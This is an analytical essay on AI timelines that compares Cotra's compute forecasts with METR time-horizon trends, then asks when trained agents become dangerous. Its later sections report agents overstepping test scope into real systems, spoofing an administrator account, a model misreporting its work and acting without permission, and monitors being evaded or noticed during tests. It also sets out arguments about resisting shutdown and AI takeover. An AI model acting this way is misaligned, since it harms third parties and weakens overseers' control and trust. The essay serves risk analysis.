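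The same objection applies in part to the horizon assumption, since Cotra based the longest horizons on the length of animal generations. It is less convincing against the forecast as a whole, because correcting the growth rates alone brings the forecast's date much closer to current estimates. A method with no connection to reality would have improved that much only by luck, which Alexander doesn't rule out.

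The reply also argued that the recent speed-up came from a new method, as Yudkowsky had predicted. Reasoning models use much more computation while answering a question, so they can improve faster than the size of their training runs suggests. A reader responded that this extra computation soon gets expensive, and that the gains from reinforcement learning were partly a one-off. Alexander acknowledges that the trend in METR's time horizons broke in 2024, but thinks the break was too small to explain much of an error measured in orders of magnitude of compute.

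One commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* defends the biological-anchors approach but agreed that the dates forecast in 2020 were too late. The commenter thought the main reason was that Cotra had left out AI's contribution to AI research. Davidson's model adds this contribution, and according to Alexander it moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Alexander replies in effect that AI had barely begun to speed up research by February 2026, so that speedup can't explain why progress had already outrun the forecast. He is right about progress up to then, but the commenter's explanation may still be right about the date of transformative AI, because much of the speedup would come in the last few years before it.

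A commenter on Alexander's essay suspected that social pressure had influenced Cotra's forecast. If she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, the commenter suggested, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander answered that only one suitable study existed, so she had little freedom in choosing that figure. She had far more freedom in choosing the horizon, since no measurement constrained it, but that isn't evidence that she adjusted it to get a respectable date.

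### Why METR's results don't rule out an anchor

Alexander concludes from METR's results that the short case, which he calls the "seconds" anchor, is wrong. AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, and are moving through tasks that take hours, without having transformed the economy. He also doubts the long case, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. He suggests that employees often leave AI companies within a year or so, but that successive employees still get valuable work done.

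The short case predicts that a model roughly as large as the brain will be transformative if developers train it with about 10³¹ FLOP on data points lasting seconds or minutes, not that an AI able to do one-minute tasks will be. Nobody has trained a model that large with that much compute, so today's smaller ones can't refute the prediction. If anything, their success at hour-long tasks slightly supports it, since developers trained them mostly on next-token prediction.

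The argument about years has a similar problem. Cotra proposed year-long horizons because it might take that long to find out which of two models learns better, and splitting a project into short parts doesn't make that comparison quicker. Alexander also says that if the necessary horizon is a few weeks to a few months, as the AI Futures Project guessed, all three anchors (seconds, hours and years) were wrong by at least a factor of ten. But these are only typical values within Cotra's cases, and the long case begins at 1.7 weeks, so it includes most of the guessed range.

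### The cost of a 27-hour effective horizon

Cotra's formula gives a more direct way to compare the two horizons. By November 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. Suppose one of them has a trillion parameters and its developer had to train it with an effective horizon of 27 hours.

The formula requires 1,700 × (10¹²)^0.8 data points, or about 6.8 × 10¹². A model of this kind performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so at four tokens a second it uses roughly 10¹³ operations per subjective second. Twenty-seven hours is about 10⁵ seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives

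6.8 × 10¹² × 10⁵ × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest training runs. If physical computation has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest run of late 2026 would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula's requirement is about 17,000 times that amount.

Chip shipments give an upper limit that doesn't depend on this extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If one developer had all of these TPUs and ran them at 40% of maximum speed, the training run would take about 270 years.

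The gap remains under different assumptions about the model. A model with 100 billion parameters would still need about 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 200 times the estimated largest run. The agent's attempts are also shorter than 27 hours when measured in subjective seconds, but they would have to be thousands of times shorter to close the gap for the trillion-parameter model.

Developers therefore produced agents with a 27-hour time horizon without using the compute that a 27-hour effective horizon would require. If the formula's data requirement is right, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a trillion-parameter model at an average effective horizon of only about six seconds. This rules out the simplest reading of the 2020 report, in which training compute rises in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do. Cotra didn't hold that view, as her example of the customer service model shows.

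However, the computation in a training run limits only the product of the horizon, H, and the number of data points, so the calculation doesn't measure H itself. The result would be the same if long tasks had long effective horizons but a pretrained model needed only a few thousand examples of them. The calculation also doesn't test what would happen if developers trained a model from scratch on 27-hour tasks, with a reward only at the end. And a transformative model might have to learn things that take much longer to judge than METR's tasks.

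### How forecasters changed their minds

Cotra revised her dates before METR had measured any time horizons. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020, her best guess for the chance by 2036 had been 18%. One of her main reasons for the change was that training on short horizons might be enough. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and progress had been surprisingly fast.

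The lower bar and the shorter horizon probably support each other. Cotra's argument for horizons of months or years assumed a model that could learn new jobs as efficiently as a person, and a less demanding target makes that assumption less necessary. She said the changes came more from further thought and conversation than from events. Two years after the report, she was already correcting the horizon assumption but not the rate of algorithmic progress that Alexander would later blame, although a reader asked about newer data suggesting that algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year.

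By 2025, forecasters had METR's time horizons to work with, and some of them changed their dates in both directions within a year. Ryan Greenblatt had thought that rapid growth in RL might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by the summer of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than its historical rate but not much faster, and that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

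Five months later, METR's enlarged set of tasks raised GPT-5's figure to 3 hours 34 minutes. This was still well short of eight hours, but the new tasks reduced the gap by about a third on a logarithmic scale. By the spring of 2026, Greenblatt had seen agents do much longer work on easily checked software projects. In his later essay for Redwood Research, he wrote that he now expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, rather than slower as he had previously expected, partly because more useful AI systems speed up AI research.

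The *AI 2027* forecasters also moved their dates in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding three to five years later than their previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. A mid-year update made the group's dates only slightly earlier.

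Cotra also revised a much shorter-term forecast. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. The longest horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 by December. She raised this to 24 because growth might have accelerated. In early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra called her prediction much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours.

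METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is weak evidence for Cotra's January forecast, though it seems to support it, because the figure comes from new and harder tasks. Cotra's January and March predictions both concerned tasks like those in the old suite. If the horizon on those tasks had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, it would have been around 70 hours in November and 90 at the end of the year, which would make the March guess closer. The old suite has too few long tasks to show which prediction was closer, so even a forecast less than a year ahead became hard to score.

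### Extrapolating time horizons

Most of these newer forecasts rely at least partly on extending the trend in time horizons until it reaches a length that seems long enough. Forecasters who do this don't have to calculate how much compute a training run needs, so they don't have to estimate the size of the brain or the effective horizon. METR also publishes new results often enough for them to correct mistakes quickly.

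Extrapolating the trend in time horizons might also have worked well in 2020, had anyone measured them then. METR later estimated horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 9 seconds for GPT-3, which give a doubling time of about seven months. Continuing that trend predicts a 12-hour horizon in mid-2027, and Opus 4.6 reached it in February 2026. Being off by less than a year and a half is impressive for such a long extrapolation, though two points make a very weak trend and nobody could have known it would last. The prediction is also about test tasks, so its accuracy can't be compared directly with that of a forecast about the economy.

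To turn the trend into a date for transformative AI, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is enough. Cotra suggests that 80 hours might be enough if long projects are bundles of shorter tasks. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project thought serious self-improvement would require a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. In *METR Time Horizons*, the forecaster who expected growth to slow guessed that a six-month horizon would let AI companies do research about twice as fast. The table extrapolates from 27 hours in November 2026, using both METR's latest doubling time and the older one.

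| 50% horizon thought sufficient | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | late 2027 | mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | late 2029 | mid-2032 |

The choice of threshold changes the date by up to two and a half years at the faster rate and by almost five at the slower one. The dates also depend on a horizon meaning the same thing at every length, which is doubtful for projects that people would normally divide among themselves. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. On that measure, a project that takes one person ten years might count as a few months, and the bottom row of the table would describe a much smaller achievement.

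The forecaster also has to choose a success rate and a kind of work. If horizons on ordinary company work are 40 times shorter than on METR's tasks, which is close to Naam's estimates, every date in the table becomes 19 months later at the faster growth rate and three years later at the slower one. The 80% horizon may also have grown differently from the 50% horizon. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80% figures rose quickly with the first reasoning models and then seemed to return to their earlier growth rate. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon caused much excitement, but its 80% horizon roughly fit that slower rate. The forecaster thought a few more models were needed to be sure.

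The forecasts also assume that growth will continue. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, horizons would take twice as long to double, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the argument implies.

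*METR Time Horizons* suggests that the relationship may not be so simple. Horizons grew about three times faster each year in 2024 and 2025 than on the old trend, without faster growth in compute. Over two years this made them about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, which is roughly the gain that two years of ordinary progress would bring. Both model families in the compute study came from before this period of rapid RL growth, or from its very beginning. But even if new methods can lengthen horizons without much more compute, compute can't keep growing at its present rate for long. The same forecaster expects that continuing this growth beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

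The AI Futures Project's model combines the two methods by using time horizons to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. It still needs an assumption about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder. When one reader set the December 2025 version so that every doubling took the same proportional increase in effective compute, it gave 2042 as the date for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median at the time was late 2029. The more optimistic dates depend on doublings becoming easier, as they would if agents became good enough at repairing their own mistakes.

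Extrapolating METR's trend doesn't remove the question of effective horizons either, because it assumes that developers will keep finding affordable ways to train agents for longer tasks. They have done so far, while most training attempts have lasted minutes or hours and a program could grade the results. If agents eventually have to learn from attempts that take weeks to judge, the extra cost would slow the trend, and forecasters would see little sign of this in the earlier data.

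## What longer task horizons imply for when trained agents become dangerous

People who fear that AI will take control from humans often worry most about agents that learn, through RL, to pursue goals over months or years. In 2020 there was reason to think such agents were far off, because training them seemed likely to take thousands or millions of times more computation than training on short problems. By late 2026 agents could do tasks that take a person days, and developers had not used nearly that much extra computation to train them. Dangerous agents could therefore arrive sooner than the 2020 estimates implied. How dangerous they would be depends partly on how they gained the ability to do long tasks.

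### The argument from long training episodes

According to the older argument, training on long episodes rewards an agent for gaining resources and avoiding interruption, because both help it later in the episode. Such training is also very expensive, so the argument concludes that agents with these tendencies will arrive late.

An agent can gain more from acquiring resources when its attempts are longer. Suppose an agent earns one point per action, but can spend its first 100 actions getting access to more computers and then earn two points per action. In an attempt of 150 actions, getting the computers leaves it with 100 points instead of 150. In an attempt of 1,000 actions, it ends with 1,800 points instead of 1,000. Getting the computers earns it more whenever the attempt is longer than 200 actions. An agent also loses more from being switched off when more actions remain. At one point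 per action, it loses ten points if someone switches it off ten actions before the end, and 900 if someone switches it off after the first 100 of 1,000 actions.

Whether the detour is worthwhile also depends on the discount factor. In a task with no fixed end, it is worthwhile only if a reward 100 steps away counts for more than half as much as an immediate one. This requires a discount factor above 0.993, or a discount horizon longer than about 145 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would do better to skip the detour.

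Michael Cohen and four colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made a stronger version of this argument in the journal *Science* in 2024. They were concerned about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people can withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove their control over it when it gets the chance. They thought tests were unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, so they proposed that governments ban developers from building such agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point about training in the 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He worried that RL on long tasks would select for agents that seek power, because power helps with almost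 any long-range objective.

The cost estimate came from Cotra's 2020 report, which was about economic growth rather than loss of control. Cohen and colleagues' proposal also depends on dangerous agents taking a lot of resources to build, since otherwise a government couldn't restrict those resources.

An agent won't necessarily learn to take a detour, such as gathering resources, just because it would help. RL reinforces behaviour that the model already tries at least occasionally. The training environment must also contain something worth gaining, and the grading must not penalise the agent for gaining it. A simulated office that resets after every attempt gives the agent little reason to accumulate anything. Even an agent that gathers resources during its tasks may have learned only a habit that helps with those tasks, with no goal that extends beyond them.

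### Affordable long training, or skills that carry over

The growth in time horizons undermines the claim that long-task ability has to be expensive, but it could have come about in two ways.

If developers have found affordable ways to train on long episodes, agents learn to do long tasks through the same training that rewards gaining resources and avoiding interruption. Both the ability and the incentive then arrive sooner than the 2020 estimates implied. If agents instead learn mostly from pretraining and short episodes, and their skills carry over to longer tasks, the ability still arrives sooner, but they were never rewarded in training for results that come weeks later. In that case, the argument from long episodes gives little reason to expect long-range goals.

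Developers' published accounts fit the second explanation better. Xiaomi's training attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, or about eight to ten hours in Cotra's subjective time, and other programs graded them soon after they ended. An agent could earn reward from a detour that helped within the attempt, but not from anything that happened the following week. In his 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt thought developers generally couldn't run RL on tasks as large as the projects agents take on in use. He thought skills might transfer from smaller tasks without too much difficulty, but expected good judgment about using resources to be somewhat hard to achieve. He also noted that the experiments an agent runs during a training attempt can cost many times more than the attempt itself, so training tasks could still get much larger.

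The leading American companies disclose less about their training than Xiaomi does. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that when METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave it internal data on pretraining, RL and the computation each used. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic redacted much of this data from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the longest training episodes are, or how much of the budget they take.

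A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers could train one copy of a pretrained model on short episodes and another on long ones, with the same total amount of practice, and test both on tasks longer than either had seen. The test tasks would offer extra computing power or access that takes time to get and pays off late. If only the copy trained on long episodes sought these resources, episode length would be the likely cause. If both did, the tendency would more likely come from pretraining or from general skill at completing tasks. The studies of episode length on puzzles and websites measured task performance, so they don't answer this question.

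The ability to complete long tasks might also bring long-range goals with it, however an agent acquires that ability. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction to extinction risk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI far more capable than people will very probably be goal-oriented and will very probably pursue the wrong goals. Nate Soares, one of its co-authors, had argued in 2023 that an AI able to complete long and unfamiliar tasks must behave as if it wants the result, because it has to keep finding ways around obstacles. This fits what is known about how agents come to complete longer tasks, since an agent that repairs its errors keeps returning to its objective. Such an agent might treat an instruction to stop as another obstacle.

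But this persistence can be narrow. Greenblatt's agents kept fixing code for what amounted to months of work, yet he sometimes had to tell them to continue. An agent that needs such reminders is not yet much like one that resists being switched off, although training it to continue without them might also encourage that resistance.

### Ability, inclination and opportunity

To cause a disaster on its own, an agent would need the ability, the inclination and an opportunity. A time horizon measures part of the ability and gives no direct information about the other two.

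METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, in which an agent runs without its developer's permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very robust. The agents cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks. In artificial scenarios, monitors caught more than 80% of the behaviour they were supposed to catch.

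If monitors caught 80% of harmful steps and each check was independent, an agent that had to get past them three times would succeed less than 1% of the time. But the checks are probably not independent, because a monitor that misses a kind of action once may miss it every time.

Anthropic's case that its models were safe uses all three elements. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. (Misalignment means that a model's behaviour or goals differ from what its developers intended.) Anthropic was less confident about its safeguards against severe, widespread misalignment, rating them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also listed the possibility that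 models' abilities and tendencies would change suddenly as they got larger.

METR assessed this part of Anthropic's case in October, in a fairly brief review that used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, thought the evidence was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The reassurance therefore depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities, and of these factors, capabilities have been growing fastest.

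OpenAI had a more concrete problem with inclination in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI publicly confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

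The argument from rewards would lead us to expect this combination, since stopping to ask delays the work and outside tools help to finish it. But this is only one model, and without knowing how OpenAI changed the training, nobody can say that longer episodes were the cause. OpenAI's tests did catch these faults before release. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, warns that catching such faults may get harder. He said that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

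Several incidents in 2026 show what agents do when they have the opportunity. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

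In four other cases, Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. The evaluation had connected them to the internet by mistake. These cases are weaker evidence of a harmful inclination, because a model that believes its target is simulated isn't choosing to attack a real one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other cases as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access that warranted a closer look, so the rate across all 481 million probably understates how often models do this when they have the opportunity. In the British test, where the model had both a hard task and a way out, it overreached about a fifth of the time.

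OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They also made an account whose name looked identical to the administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. Moody (2026) recounts this in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* but objects to the word "rogue", which he thinks makes software sound human and obscures the real issues.

His caution is reasonable. In the British test and on the wiki, agents used access or accounts that nobody had meant them to use, apparently to finish their assigned tasks. This is evidence that agents will gather resources within a task, but not that they want resources for some purpose of their own. Gathering resources in this way doesn't require training on episodes longer than a few hours.

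### Danger through faster AI research

Even agents with no harmful inclination could also bring danger sooner by speeding up AI research. Their developers would then reach much more capable systems earlier, with less time to make them safe. Faster research might also make it practical to train on very long episodes, and then the argument about long-range goals would apply after all.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks,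 and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check it. The report also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If physical computation keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments. If both matter equally, doubling or tripling the pace with the same computation for experiments requires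 four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settled on about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. At Epoch's growth rates of 3.6 times a year for computation and 3.0 for algorithms, doubling the pace of overall progress requires about ten times as much labour, even before ideas get harder to find. An overall speed-up of 1.4 times requires about 3.5 times as much labour, and a speed-up of 1.1 times requires only about 1.5 times as much. METR's range therefore includes both modest and very large improvements in productivity.

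What happens next depends on how much each advance speeds up the next. At twice the old speed, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each such step doubles the speed again, the next takes three months, then six weeks, and the total never exceeds a year. If each step raises the speed by only 20%, the total approaches three years. Both cases assume unlimited progress, which is impossible, but they show how a moderate disagreement about this feedback can become a large one about dates. Cotra's version of the extrapolation, which she called naive, reached superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year.

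Forecasters had expected this kind of acceleration to require much longer time horizons. In late 2025, Greenblatt sketched what would have to happen for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 to come true. The table is based on Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The task lengths in the table are for engineering work inside an AI company.

| Date in the scenario | Tasks AI completes more often than not | Effect on research engineers |
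|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Fully automated |

Greenblatt thought the whole sequence very unlikely and put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He assumed that horizons on ordinary tasks inside an AI company were about half those on METR's tasks, and later revised this to between a third and a half. By the later estimate, METR's 27 hours in November 2026 corresponds to 9 to 14 hours, a little beyond the scenario's first row. But Cotra's estimate of the effect on research labour at Anthropic is higher than the figure for September.

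The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra's figure covers all research labour, Greenblatt's covers only engineering, and Anthropic's staff use stronger models than the public can. Even so, the forecaster who guessed that a six-month horizon would double the speed of AI research probably set the threshold too high. If METR's central estimate is right, the doubling came when public models' measured horizon was about one thirty-seventh as long.

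One likely explanation is that agents can be useful without doing whole research projects. In the 2026 essay, Greenblatt listed parts of AI research that are easy to check, such as writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools and testing prompts. Choosing ideas and interpreting expensive experiments still require judgment. He expected companies that automated only the checkable parts to run into bottlenecks quickly, but thought fast engineers with mediocre judgment could still speed things up a great deal. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

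Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones.

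### When the danger might come

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that no person, including the US president, could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

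Christiano also thought some of the danger was much closer. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he estimated a chance of about one in three that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers didn't slow down, and a takeover risk of around 10% over the same year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these estimates imply that superintelligence arriving within the year would have about a 30% chance of taking over by the end of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms, arguing that their security is too weak to keep a dangerous system, or the methods for building it, from being stolen.

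Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre, without years of real-world training, could still become too capable for people to compete with or control. He also thinks it would be good at learning from experience once it got out. If shorter exercises can teach an AI to learn efficiently on the job, it would not need Cotra's long horizons, with year-long training episodes for each job.

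Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI Futures Project's timelines shrank dramatically after METR's study. Patel thought in December 2025 that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, but now expects superintelligence by 2030. The estimates in the table are hard to compare because they are for different events.

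| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 | Just under 30% |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | An AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 | Below 50%, but not far below |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | About one in three |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
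| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% |

"Full automation" can mean very different things. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines it as the point at which the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. An earlier milestone is AI that can make any progress at all without people. She warns that when a milestone seems only a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple the expected wait.

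The best reason to expect a longer wait is that agents still have poor judgment. In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt thought their judgment was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He suspected that it depended mainly on pretraining, which he thought was progressing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. At that rate, agents seemed at least several years from matching top researchers at choosing experiments. In METR's November tests, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which also suggests that agents have poor judgment.

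Poor judgment might delay a takeover less than it delays the automation of research, because an agent gets clear feedback when it breaks into a computer system or copies itself to another machine. But it wouldn't get clear feedback on keeping control of a country. Christiano's scenario includes an AI that recruits human allies and, according to Gibbs, creates enough confusion that the public can't tell whether the AI or the government is to blame. An agent would have few chances to practise this and would have to judge people's reactions well the first time. The delay could still be short if fast research on checkable problems also produces better judgment.

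Other people expect powerful AI soon but think it will take a long time to change the physical world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects this view explains most of the remaining disagreement about how urgent the risk is. Slow progress in factories and laboratories would give governments more time to respond, but it offers less protection against an AI that acts mainly through computers and people.

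### A time horizon as a danger threshold

The same model has very different time horizons on different kinds of work, so even if agents became dangerous at a particular horizon, regulators would find it hard to use METR's measurements to act before models reached it. In early 2026, the best public model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Greenblatt's estimates imply about 4 to 6 hours on ordinary tasks inside an AI company, and about 240 hours on software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That model would have been far below a threshold of one working month (167 hours) on METR's tasks but already above it on those software projects.

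The success rate an agent needs also depends on what happens when it fails. An agent that can try to break into thousands of computers without anyone noticing needs to succeed only occasionally. An agent hiding from its developer may get just one chance, because a single failure would alert people. It would therefore need a long horizon at 99% reliability, which METR's tasks can't measure.

Different dangers also begin at different horizon lengths. METR's pilot found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment when the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours. Keeping one running despite a determined effort to shut it down would take much more, perhaps including weeks of careful work in secret. AI may have doubled the pace of Anthropic's research even though no public model had passed any of the horizon thresholds of weeks or months that forecasters had proposed.

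Direct measurements are therefore more useful as thresholds than task horizons. METR can estimate how much AI speeds up research, as it did at Anthropic, and can test whether agents evade monitoring. According to URIBurner, agents scored about 72% on a subversion test in METR's pilot, compared with about 90% for human experts. Such tests measure something closer to the harm in question than how long a programmer would need for a typical task. As with task horizons, though, the results may be misleading if a model notices the test and behaves differently.

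Time horizons can still indicate when an older safety assessment needs repeating. METR's October review judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, mostly because their capabilities were limited. But horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, so by the time METR published the review, the best models could already do tasks almost twice as long.
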